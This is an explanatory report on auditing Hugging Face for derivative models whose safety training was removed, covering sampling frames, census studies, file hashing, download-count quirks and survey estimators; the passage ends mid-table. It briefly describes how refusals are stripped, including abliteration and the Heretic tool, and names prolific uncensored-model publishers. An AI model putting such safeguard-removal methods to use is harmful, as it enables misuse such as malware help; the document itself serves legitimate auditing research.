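# How researchers sample, trace and audit derivative models on model hubs

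## What a model hub holds and why it cannot be tested in full

A model hub is a website where people publish artificial intelligence (AI) models for others to download. The company Hugging Face runs the largest, the Hugging Face Hub. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights. The standard definition of open source is stricter and also requires a data recipe. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in *The state of open source AI* (2026) and found none that included one.

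Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware and change it. Developers of large language models usually train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. The effect of this safety training is stored in the weights, so a person who alters them can weaken or remove it and publish the result on the same hub as the original. Researchers who audit the hub want to know how many such models it holds and how much they matter.

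Researchers work with repositories, each of which is one entry on the hub. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes repositories as version-controlled folders, which keep a history of every change. A repository may contain several files of weights, or a copy of weights someone else published first, so the number of repositories is not the number of distinct models.

A model's weights usually come with a model card, a text file that the hub displays as the repository's front page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training, datasets and test results. At the top of the file, the publisher can fill in structured fields such as licence and language, and the hub turns most of these into tags that users can filter searches by. One field, base_model, names the parent model. All of this is voluntary, and nobody verifies what a publisher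 enters as the parent, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, a paper on tracing models from their weights.

The hub itself adds a download count. It records requests for certain files in the repository, so it does not measure how many people use the model (Hugging Face, *Models Download Stats*). *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes models popular, used the count for the past 30 days.

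### Ways of making a derivative

A derivative is a model made from another model. Its lineage is the chain of parents that leads back to the base model, the first model in the chain. There are five common ways to make a derivative.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, usually much less than the original was trained on. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. The maker can instead train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, while keeping the original weights frozen, which takes less compute. If the maker uploads only the adapter, users also need the parent model to run it.

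Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, most simply by taking a weighted average of the corresponding numbers. It needs no training data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, describes merging's purpose as combining the strengths of models that specialise in different tasks. In weight editing, the maker calculates a change to particular weights and applies it without training.

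Quantization stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes at the usual precision, while Bin Adil and Aamir worked with a 4.4-gigabyte quantized copy of one such model, Mistral-7B. The smaller copy fits on an ordinary laptop and behaves much like the original. A derivative that only compresses or converts existing weights is a repackaged copy. Hugging Face suggests that publishers put quantized versions in a separate repository, which is one reason the same model appears on the hub many times.

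The hub lists four possible relations between a model and its parent: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. It has no label for weight editing, so an edited model gets either a label that does not quite fit or none.

These steps can follow one another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the declared parents to draw family trees for the whole hub. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions come directly from Granite 3.1. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants, yet the tree runs to five generations. If somebody removes a safeguard from a second-generation model, it may well be missing from all that model's descendants, whether or not their makers know.

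Most reasons for making a derivative are harmless, such as wanting a model that handles medical vocabulary or one that fits on a phone. But some makers set out to weaken or remove refusals, and the result is usually called an uncensored model. These models are easy to find. In late October 2026, four of the thirty entries on the first page of trending models in Hugging Face's *Models* listing had names that advertised missing safeguards. A name is only the publisher's claim, and a model with a neutral name may have lost as many safeguards.

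### The size of the hub and the cost of testing it

Hugging Face reached its millionth model more than 1,000 days after tracking began in March 2022, and its second million 335 days later, according to AI World, a site that charts activity on the hub.

To test a language model's safeguards, a tester installs it, sends it a set of harmful requests and records how many it answers. Lin and colleagues considered doing this for the whole hub but rejected it as infeasible. They put the number of language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 at 700,000 and the time to install each one at ten minutes or more. Installation alone would take at least 7 million minutes, or more than 13 years on one machine. (Their 700,000 probably includes image, speech and other models, since the hub reached one million models of all kinds only later.) The table applies the same ten minutes to later counts.

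| Date | Models or repositories on the hub | Source of the count | Years to install all on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 700,000 | Lin and colleagues | 13 |
| 2025 snapshot | 1.86 million | Laufer and colleagues | 35 |
| 28 February 2026 | 2,669,509 | Wu and colleagues | 51 |
| July 2026 | 2.9 million | Bin Adil and Aamir | 55 |
| Late October 2026 | 3,192,960 | Hugging Face | 61 |

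The questions come on top. If a tester sent each model 100 requests and each answer took six seconds, the total would double.

Ten minutes is a crude average. Many repositories are tiny. Wu and colleagues removed everything smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 0.3 gigabytes) from a list of 1.9 million repositories, which halved the list, and some of what they removed contained no model. Many other repositories hold image or speech models, so a test of text refusals does not apply to them. At the other extreme, the trending page in October included language models with 763 billion weights. At the precision where 7 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes, one of these would need about 1.6 terabytes, and no single ordinary machine could run it.

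A larger budget would also shorten the wait, since a thousand machines could install every model on the hub as of October 2026 in about three weeks. A large technology company could presumably pay for that, so the obstacle is cost rather than anything more fundamental, but the cost rules it out for a university group. The work would also have to continue as the hub grows. Between the February and October counts in the table, the hub added more than 2,000 models a day, enough to keep fifteen machines busy with installation alone. Even a single family is too much for one machine. Hugging Face's report for summer 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, put the growth in derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 180 to 210 repositories a day. At ten minutes each, a day's new Qwen derivatives take 30 to 35 hours to install.

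### Four decisions in every audit

Nobody tests every model on a hub, so an audit examines only some of them. Its designer has to decide which models to list, which of those to sample for closer examination, how to label or test each sampled model, and what to infer about the rest.

Suppose a hobbyist takes an open-weight chat model with 7 billion weights, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses anything, and uploads it as "lantern-7b". The hobbyist writes no model card, adds no tags and leaves the base_model field empty. About a third of the models in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot also had no card. After a month, lantern-7b has one like and 60 downloads. A stranger has quantized it and published the smaller copy from another account, where it has 4,000 downloads.

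An audit can find lantern-7b only if the model is on the list the audit samples from, called the sampling frame. One way to build a frame is to search for words that suggest a model lacks safeguards. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census of such models, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for 55 terms and added everything published by 15 known and prolific makers, which gave 17,727 candidates. This method is efficient if makers advertise what they have done, and many do. But lantern-7b has a neutral name, no text for a search to match and an unknown maker, so it would not be among the candidates. Statisticians call the distortion caused by such omissions coverage error, and later stages of the audit cannot recover the missing models.

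Researchers can instead request every repository from the hub's public interface, page by page, as Wu and colleagues did in February 2026. That list would include lantern-7b, but it is too long to use unfiltered, and the filters can exclude as many relevant models as a keyword search does. Wu and colleagues dropped repositories less than 180 days old, then the very small ones, then those with fewer than two likes. This left 66,909 of 2,669,509 repositories, or 2.5 percent. The likes filter alone cut the list from 967,002 to its final size. These filters are sensible for a study of popularity, because models that nobody has rated provide little evidence about what makes models popular. In a safety audit, however, either the age filter or the likes filter would exclude lantern-7b, which is less than 180 days old and has only one like.

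Running models takes far more computing than listing them, so researchers often test very few. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories and tested 20 modified models, which its abstract calls representative. How well 20 models can represent thousands depends on how the researchers picked them. If they pick the most downloaded models, they will miss lantern-7b, although they might include its quantized copy. If they draw 1,000 repositories at random from the hub's 3.2 million, they have about a 1 in 3,200 chance of including lantern-7b, or any other given repository. Random sampling is still better for estimating what share of the hub has some property, since the estimate does not depend on including any particular model, but it is a poor way to find rare and dangerous models.

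Suppose that lantern-7b is listed and drawn in the sample. The auditor then has to label it, and the easiest way is to read what the publisher wrote. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its 17,727 candidates into categories, and kept 12,360 repositories related to removing safeguards. Lin and colleagues instead used the links between models, reasoning that a model with an uncensored parent or a harmful training dataset is probably uncensored too. Neither method works for lantern-7b, which has no description, declared parent or dataset, so its label should be "unknown". An audit that files such cases under "no sign of a problem" will undercount uncensored models, especially where the documentation is worst.

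Running the model partly makes up for the missing text. The tester sends harmful requests and measures the compliance rate, the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Lantern-7b would answer nearly all of them. But chat models expect input in a particular format, which a card would normally specify, and a model that receives the wrong format may return nonsense that counts as neither an answer nor a refusal. The tester also cannot tell, without knowing the parent, whether someone removed the model's safeguards or it never had any. Some studies treat this difference as unimportant. Lin and colleagues, for example, count any model that lacks proper safeguards as uncensored, including original models whose developers never added them. But the difference is central for researchers who want to know what derivative makers do to safety training.

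How researchers choose and count models limits what they can conclude about the models nobody examined. The 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs kept are 70 percent of its candidates. That percentage measures how well the search terms worked, not a share of the hub. A random sample can support estimates for the whole hub, but only of repositories. It would count lantern-7b and its quantized copy as two uncensored models, even though they share the same altered behaviour, and it would give the one with 60 downloads the same weight as the one with 4,000.

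A large hub can contain thousands of uncensored models even when a random sample contains none. If an auditor tested 1,000 repositories at random and found no uncensored models, the usual 95 percent confidence limit would still allow a rate of about 3 in 1,000, or more than 9,000 repositories on a hub of 3.2 million.

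## Which repositories count as derivatives, and how copies are counted

Researchers who want a list of uncensored models usually search by keyword, because a random sample would turn up few or none. The total then depends on the search terms and filters, which determine which repositories the researchers can find, and on the unit of counting, which determines whether ten copies of one altered model count as ten models or one.

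### The 10a Labs census

The census in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* covers repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The search covered models and datasets and used 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese. 10a Labs classed 43 of the terms as high-signal and 12 as dependent on context. A model with a neutral name and no card could become a candidate only through the full listings from 15 prolific accounts.

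GPT-5 then put each of the 17,727 candidates into one of five categories.

| Category | Repositories | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 | 19.6% |
| Repackaged copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 | 46.1% |
| Merge | 547 | 3.1% |
| Malicious dataset | 178 | 1.0% |
| False positive | 5,367 | 30.3% |

The first four rows add up to the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs kept. This total overstates the number of distinct models, because 178 of the repositories are datasets and about two thirds are copies. The 3,471 "original" repositories are themselves derivatives of models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and others. They count as original only because someone changed the safety behaviour of the weights instead of copying weights that someone else had changed.

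10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the candidates once, and nobody compared its labels with human judgments, so its precision (the share of kept repositories that belong there) and recall (the share of relevant candidates that it kept) are unknown. A modest error rate would probably change the total little, because wrongly kept and wrongly rejected repositories partly cancel out. The split between originals and copies is more sensitive to errors. If 5 percent of the supposed copies were really originals, the number of copies per original would fall from 2.4 to 2.0.

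### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs divides the accounts behind these repositories into producers, who change a model's safety behaviour, and redistributors, who only convert the changed models into formats that run on ordinary computers, usually by quantizing them. The census found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. About 250 of the producers (24 percent) also redistribute.

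About 61 percent of producers published only one uncensored model. Together, these models make up less than a fifth of the originals, while 22 accounts made 31 percent. Copying is even more concentrated. The largest copier, mradermacher, published 2,905 of the 8,164 copies, Triangle104 published 936 and RichardErkhov 364, for a combined 52 percent. RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so these three accounts may be two operations.

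The accounts choose models in different ways, which affects how strongly a copy indicates demand. mradermacher takes requests from the public, with roughly 3,000 discussions so far, and automates part of the conversion. Triangle104 picked models whose names or metadata contained uncensoring terms. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and the uncensored ones seem to be incidental. (10a Labs puts the uncensored share of the account's output at 6 percent, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4 percent.) A copy from a request queue suggests that at least one person wanted the model, but a copy from a pipeline that converts nearly everything is very weak evidence of demand.

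The figure of 2.4 copies per original is total copies divided by total originals, and the copies are very unevenly distributed. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 originals, from which other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine per original. Without huihui-ai, the average drops to 1.9. The account made 5.5 percent of the originals, but a repository drawn at random from the 12,360 has about a 16 percent chance of being one of its models or a copy of one.

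The average may also be too low, because many of the originals were new. In late 2025 a developer released Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration with a single command. Abliteration is a kind of weight editing that finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing, and changes the weights so that the model can no longer represent it. Producers uploaded about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. At those rates, about 44 percent of the originals were uploaded after the release, so redistributors had little time to copy them before data collection ended.

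### One altered model, many repositories

Totals can vary widely depending on whether researchers count repositories or acts of removing safeguards. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned the uncensored model Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition from the creator of the Dolphin family, who made it from a model by the French company Mistral. 10a Labs found 73 copies of it on the hub. The original and its copies count as 74 uncensored models by repository, but they result from a single act of removing safeguards.

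A count of originals can contain copies too. mrrob5011 and Andri1 each have a repository with the same name as one that Dolphin published, and their model cards contain the same sample question about informal ways to say goodbye in French. Both appear to be unmodified re-uploads. But the hub's page for mrrob5011's version lists Mistral's model as the parent and does not mention Dolphin's, so anyone relying on that field would count that version as a separate derivative of Mistral's model.

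Such a re-upload does not fit the census's categories well. 10a Labs defines a copy as a conversion into a deployment format, and a plain re-upload converts nothing. Its card describes a model whose maker deliberately removed the safeguards, so a classifier that reads the card would probably label it an original. If one in ten of the 3,471 originals were such re-uploads, there would be about 3,120 actual originals and an average of 2.7 copies of each.

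Publishers' habits also change the count, because not all of them follow the advice in Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* to give each set of weights its own repository. The mradermacher account makes two repositories for a single model. One, *ice-AI-i1-GGUF*, offers "weighted" quantizations, which use a sample of text to help determine which weights keep more precision. It links to a second repository of "static" quantizations, made without such a sample. If most of the account's 2,905 copies came in pairs like this, they would represent only about 1,450 models. Other publishers keep several variants in one repository. *EXL3 Quantization Requests*, a hub page about a different quantization format, lists eight sizes for each model, each stored in its own branch, a parallel version of the files within the same repository. These eight variants count as one repository, but they would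 count as eight if the publisher followed the checklist.

Counting repositories is still appropriate for some questions. Someone who wants to know how hard it would be to remove a model from the hub needs to know about all 74 repositories, because deleting one leaves 73. But 74 is far too high as a measure of how often people remove safeguards, or of how many different behaviours a tester has to examine.

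### What file hashes can and cannot match

Researchers can find exact copies by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from each file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do, so this method can find duplicates among millions of files without comparing every pair. Hugging Face already uses hashes to avoid storing the same file twice.

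Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the model files on the hub in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*. Of 5,688,779 files, 1,182,818 (about 21 percent) were exact duplicates. A third of all repositories, 506,337, contained at least one duplicate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to users re-uploading popular models unchanged.

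One matching file is enough to put a repository in that third, even if everything else in it is new, so it does not follow that a third of the hub consists of copied models. The duplicates also account for only 8.2 percent of the stored data, so they are smaller than the average model file. A match can also be misleading. If someone uploads an unchanged copy of a parent model with an adapter that removes its refusals, the large file matches the parent exactly, but the model behaves differently once the user loads the adapter.

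The opposite error, missing a copy, is more common in a census of copies. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single changed byte can hide everything else that two files have in common. A re-uploader who saved Dolphin's ten files as five would produce five new hashes from the same weights. Converting the weights to another file format or editing a line of descriptive text at the start of each file would also produce new hashes.

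Hashing smaller pieces solves part of this problem. A model's weights are divided into tensors, blocks of numbers each belonging to a particular part of the model. The two most common file formats on the hub begin with a header that gives the name, shape and position of every tensor. Wang and colleagues used the header to find the tensors and calculated a hash for each one. This method recognises weights even if they are split across a different number of files. It also finds partial copies, such as a fine-tune with some layers unchanged.

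But a hash shows only whether two pieces of data are identical. Full fine-tuning usually changes most tensors slightly, and each changed tensor gets an unrelated hash. Quantization also changes the stored numbers, so a quantized tensor's hash does not match the original's. Hashes can show that two accounts have posted the same quantized file, but they cannot connect that file to the full-precision model. Most of the 8,164 copies in the 10a Labs census are quantized, so researchers need names, declared parents or a measure of weight similarity to group them with their originals.

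Names and declared parents can also fail to identify a model's source. 10a Labs could not determine whose model 777 of its 12,360 repositories were derived from. Most of these were copies of models with invented names and no declared parent. If the stranger who quantized lantern-7b in the earlier example had renamed the copy, neither its hash nor its page would connect it to the original.

### Three sampling frames

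Two earlier studies also searched the hub for uncensored models, each using its own sampling frame and definition. GGUF, which appears in the table, is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and most GGUF files hold quantized weights.

| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 18 terms in names, tags and model cards | 15 uncensoring terms, 41 names of mainstream models, one directory of uncensored models, and models behind web applications | 55 terms, plus everything from 15 accounts |
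| Cut-off date | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| Candidates | Not reported | 17,104 | 17,727 |
| Number kept | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| What counts as uncensored | Any text-generating model that matches a term | Any language model without proper safeguards | A model whose safety behaviour someone changed on purpose, and copies of it |
| Compressed copies among those kept | At least 4,609 (GGUF only) | 8,647 | 8,164 |

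The counts of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360 cover different periods, so they are not interchangeable estimates of the number of uncensored models. The 10a Labs census excludes everything published before January 2024, while the oldest models in Lin and colleagues' list date from March 2022. The counts also don't show simple growth over time, because the count of 11,598 is older than the count of 8,608.

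The three studies also differed in how they chose which candidates to keep. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* filtered out other kinds of software, such as image generators and speech recognisers, and kept every doubtful case. It never checked whether a repository's maker had removed any safeguards. Its search terms include "unsafe", which could also appear on the card of a model that detects unsafe text. Lin and colleagues kept the candidates that UFinder, their link-based classifier, labelled uncensored. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to judge each candidate, and its total includes datasets.

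Leaving out the compressed copies greatly reduces the totals, to about 4,000 for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2,950 for Lin and colleagues and 4,000 for the 10a Labs census. The two figures of 4,000 probably match by coincidence, since they cover different periods and one still includes copies in formats other than GGUF.

The overlap between two lists of repositories can be used to estimate how many models both missed, but the estimate would be unreliable for the lists of 8,608 and 11,598. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations: they mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two lists of n₁ and n₂ repositories have m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. With 6,000 names in common (an invented figure), the estimate for these lists would be about 16,600. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't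 make a repository more likely to be on the other. But both searches looked for words such as "uncensored", so a model advertised with such words is likely to be on both lists, and lantern-7b is likely to be on neither. This would make the estimate too low, perhaps by a lot. The method also requires both lists to describe the same population, and these do not.

### Hard cases for the definition

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see in cases near the boundary.

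Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a language model that its developer released without safeguards. Lin and colleagues count it as uncensored, and with nearly 20 million downloads it is the most downloaded model on their list. It does not qualify under the 10a Labs definition, because nobody removed safeguards from it. Lin and colleagues' choice makes sense for a study of crime, since a criminal presumably does not care whether a model's safeguards were removed or never added. But the choice greatly affects any total that includes downloads, because Mistral-7B-v0.1 and four older models also released without safeguards (GPT-J-6B and three sizes of GPT-Neo) account for about 28 percent of all downloads on the list.

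Derivatives of models without safety training are even harder to classify. Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1, and the people who made its training datasets deliberately removed text that teaches a model to refuse. Someone therefore intended the result not to refuse, but the parent had no safety training to lose. Lin and colleagues count it as uncensored. Under the 10a Labs definition, it may or may not count, depending on whether the person classifying it gives more weight to the intention or to the change from the parent.

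Role-play models take on a character in a story or a game. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay" and "role-play" among its search terms. Some makers of these models remove refusals, often to allow sexual content, and Lin and colleagues found role-play of that kind in the descriptions of 3,446 of their 11,598 models. Others may only have trained a model on fiction, and that model could still refuse a request for malware just as its parent does. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* does not give the number of repositories that matched only the role-play terms, but its author stored the results of each search separately, so it should be possible to recount without them.

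A merge with one uncensored parent may inherit only part of that parent's behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested Konstanta-7B, a merge of two models, with 55 harmful prompts, and counted every response that contained none of 227 known refusal phrases as compliance. The compliance rate was 85 percent for one parent, PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a, 47 percent for the other, and 58 percent for the merge. Whether 58 percent makes the merge uncensored depends on the threshold the researcher chooses, and the models that Lin and colleagues had labelled censored averaged 23 percent. A keyword search would miss this merge, because nothing in the name "Konstanta-7B" suggests missing safeguards. 10a Labs avoids part of the difficulty by putting merges in a separate category.

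Quantized copies are the easiest to classify by behaviour. In the same tests, a small sample of compressed models averaged 68 percent, against 72 percent for the models they came from. It is reasonable to call a quantized copy of an uncensored model uncensored, and all three studies include such copies in their totals. Counting each copy as another uncensored model is a separate decision, which changes the main figure in the 10a Labs census from 3,471 originals to 12,360 repositories.

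## Using download counts to choose and weight models

A count of repositories ignores popularity, so researchers use download counts to choose which models to test and to weight the results. Whether this works depends on what the hub counts as a download and on the sampling design, since two samples that both favour popular models can be suited to quite different questions.

### What the hub counts as a download

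Loading a model usually means requesting several files from the hub. To avoid counting one load several times, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files". By default the query file is config.json, a small text file that describes the model's structure. Every request for it counts as a download, even a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it. The hub can therefore record a download when nobody has downloaded the model's weights.

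The hub uses a different rule for GGUF, the usual format for compressed copies, and counts every file request as a download. Copying a whole repository with twelve compressed sizes therefore adds twelve downloads, although most people fetch only one file. If the quantized copy of lantern-7b is in GGUF format, the hub counted its 4,000 downloads and the original's 60 by different rules.

The rules can also leave real downloads uncounted. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that the hub recorded none of their model's downloads. The hub counted downloads only after the publisher added a dummy config.yaml file.

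Automated software inflates download counts, sometimes greatly. Hugging Face's *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM*, from the company's internal testing account, has shown 316,506 downloads in a month. It has no likes and no model card, and its name suggests a very small model with random weights, which would be useful only for checking that software runs. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak reported about 11 downloads of a private model that its owner had never used. Hugging Face staff confirmed that the company's hosted inference service, which runs models for visitors to model pages, was raising the count.

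Repeated requests also add to the count. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* states that the hub merges requests for a dataset from one internet address within five minutes. The documentation for models mentions no such rule, and a note in *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the download figures shown to publishers include repeat downloads by the same user. An organisation can buy logs that distinguish between users, but only for its own repositories, so an outside researcher cannot remove the repeats.

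Loading a saved copy of a model can add to its download count. Hugging Face's Python library stores each file it fetches in a cache on the user's computer. But loading a cached file still sends a request to check for a newer version, as Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* explains. If the file is config.json, this request should count as another download. A user who switches on offline mode sends no requests, so their runs aren't counted.

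The largest undercount probably comes from companies that serve models to others. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of open language model adoption, Lambert and Brand (2026) point out that a large deployment may count as a single download if the operator keeps its own copy. A cloud service with a million customers would then add the same amount to the count as one person who downloads the model for personal use.

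Download counts also depend on the period they cover. The hub's default figure covers the last 30 days, so it can fall from one day to the next, which puzzled an academic user in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. A separate field gives the total since the repository's creation. That total should never fall, but in June 2026 it did for several models, as a user who recorded it daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). In five days it fell by 8.6 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, 3.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 10.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Subtracting one total from the next to estimate new downloads would have given minus 1.7 million for Qwen3.5-4B. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue and said the team was working on it.

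### Cleaning five years of downloads

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied which developers and countries dominate the supply of open models. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team used its internal weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, which are better data than the public download counts.

One group of researchers counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. They then dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads because hardly anyone except its developer was likely to be using it. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads.

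The daily limit removes bursts of requests but still counts automated downloads that repeat every day. A test job that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a person who downloads the model once and then uses it offline every day adds one. The nightly job would also bring an otherwise unused model above the 200-download threshold in less than seven months.

How much the threshold affects a safety audit depends on the question. The roughly one million models that Longpre and colleagues dropped account for 2.4 percent of downloads, so leaving them out can shift a download-weighted result by at most 2.4 percentage points. But an audit that excludes them provides no information about 55 percent of the hub's models. The threshold would exclude Lantern-7b, for example, because it has only 60 downloads.

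Longpre and colleagues also paid trained annotators to collect details that the hub often lacks, such as training methods and parent models. They sampled the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. These 53,000 weekly places went to only 2,875 different models, each of which appeared in an average of 18 weeks. This "head sample" accounts for 49.6 percent of downloads. (In its spring report on open source, Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6 percent to the 200 most downloaded models, probably because it confused the weekly 200 with the full sample.) A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that trends in the head sample describe heavily used models and should not be read as frequencies across the hub.

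Downloads look even more concentrated in more recent figures. Hugging Face's analysis of the first eight months of 2026, as summarised in news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), covers 2.96 million repositories. Of these, 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. The share below 200 downloads was 55 percent in Longpre and colleagues' data, but the two analyses probably count downloads differently, so the increase is not good evidence that the long tail has grown. Only about 426,000 models reached 200 downloads in the newer analysis, half as many as a year earlier, and mass deletion on that scale seems unlikely.

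### The one-year window

Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to old automated software that keeps loading models without really using them. Their example is OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. Few people use it, but vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads it in its automated tests.

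A busy software project can run such tests very often. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day. If each change had led to one fresh download of a test model, that model would have gained 1,918 downloads. The daily limit would reduce this to 30 if all the requests came from one user, but would reduce it much less if they came from many machines that the hub cannot link.

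Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that a better or more efficient version usually appears within a year, so most real users will have moved on. In the revised version of their paper, they repeated the analysis with a six-month window and with none. Both analyses showed the same main pattern, with downloads becoming less concentrated on a few models and developers, then more concentrated again in 2025. Without a window, however, old models such as BERT, which many programs use to process text, remained prominent for years.

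The one-year window suits a study of changing market shares, but it could mislead a safety audit. An uncensored model still works after a year, and some users may prefer a familiar one. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list of uncensored models, dates from 2023, so the window would exclude every download after its first year. To exclude automated traffic without excluding old models, an auditor would need data on individual requests, which the public counts do not provide.

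### Crediting a derivative or its base model

A download of a derivative can count towards the derivative or its base model. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid, and for some analyses they credit the base model. They trace the downloaded model's declared parents back to a model with no known parent, and credit the download to that model's developer. If a model declares several parents, as a merge should, they follow only the first. They credit downloads of a model with no declared parent to its own developer.

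Whether researchers credit downloads to the uploader or to the base model matters because companies and volunteers who repackage models attract so many downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which mainly publishes converted copies of other developers' models, received 16.4 percent of downloads, more than any other account. Crediting the base models would move most of these downloads to the original developers, as long as the copies are labeled with their base models.

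For an audit of safeguards, it is more useful to credit a repackaged copy's downloads to the model whose behaviour it shares than to credit them to the base model or count each repository separately. Suppose that the uncensored model lantern-7b and its quantized copy both declared their parents correctly. Under this rule, lantern-7b would have 4,060 downloads. Crediting the base model would give all of them to a company whose model still refuses harmful requests, and lantern-7b would vanish from the results. Counting each repository separately would leave lantern-7b with 60 downloads and make it look negligible. The auditor can test one model and apply the result to both repositories, but only if the lineage is known.

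### Three ways to sample by popularity

A hypothetical hub with 1,000 models and a million downloads shows how much the sampling design matters. Ten models have 90,000 downloads each, and the other 990 have about 101 each. One of the ten popular models and 495 of the other 990 are harmful.

Harmful models therefore make up 49.6 percent of what people publish (496 of 1,000 repositories) but 14 percent of what they download (140,000 of a million downloads).

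**Taking the top k.** An auditor who tests the ten most downloaded models finds that one is harmful, a rate of 10 percent. This rate is exact for those ten models, but it doesn't estimate either of the other two figures. The results do put limits on the download-weighted share. The ten models account for 90 percent of all downloads, and the harmful one accounts for 9 percent. The share would therefore be 9 percent if none of the remaining models were harmful and 19 percent if all of them were. The true share, 14 percent, is within this range.

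On the real hub, these limits can be too wide to be useful or fairly narrow. Longpre and colleagues' head sample leaves out 50.4 percent of downloads, so even perfect tests of all 2,875 models would leave a range of 50 percentage points. But if 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads, testing those roughly 44,000 repositories would narrow the range to 0.8 points. One machine could install them in about 10 months at ten minutes each. The same tests would barely narrow the range for the share of repositories that are harmful.

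An auditor can draw models at random, with each model's chance of selection proportional to its downloads. A model with 90,000 of a million downloads has a 9 percent chance of selection at every draw and can be drawn more than once. The share of draws that land on harmful models is then an unbiased estimate of the download-weighted share of harmful models. In 100 draws from the invented hub, the auditor would expect 90 to land on the ten popular models, including 9 on the harmful one, and 10 to land on obscure models, about 5 of them harmful. The expected share of harmful draws is therefore about 14 percent.

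The same draws can also estimate the number of harmful repositories, if the auditor corrects for the unequal chances. The standard method is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which the American statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943:

Ŷ = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of draws, and the sum runs over all of them. For each model drawn, yᵢ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and pᵢ is its chance of selection at each draw. Dividing by pᵢ gives more weight to models that were unlikely to be drawn. The estimator is unbiased because a model contributes yᵢ / pᵢ with probability pᵢ, so its expected contribution to each draw is yᵢ. Summed over the whole hub, these expected contributions equal the true number of harmful models.

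In the example, each draw of the popular harmful model contributes 1/0.09, or about 11. An obscure model has a 1 in 9,900 chance of being drawn each time, so a harmful one contributes 9,900. With 9 draws of the popular model and 5 of obscure harmful ones, the estimate is (9 × 11.1 + 5 × 9,900) / 100, or 496 models, which is the true number. But the result depends heavily on luck. If 6 draws had landed on obscure harmful models instead of 5, the estimate would have been 595.

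To stratify by popularity, the auditor groups the models by number of downloads and samples at random within each group. In the invented hub, the natural choice is to test all ten popular models and a random sample of the other 990. Weighting the two groups' rates by number of models estimates the rate among repositories, while weighting them by downloads estimates the rate among downloads.

The table compares the designs and adds a simple random sample. The figures after "±" are standard errors in percentage points, which measure how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. Making 100 draws in proportion to downloads requires only about 20 tests, because the popular models are drawn repeatedly.

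| Design | Models tested | Harmful share of repositories (true value 49.6%) | Harmful share of downloads (true value 14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 10 | No estimate | Between 9% and 19% |
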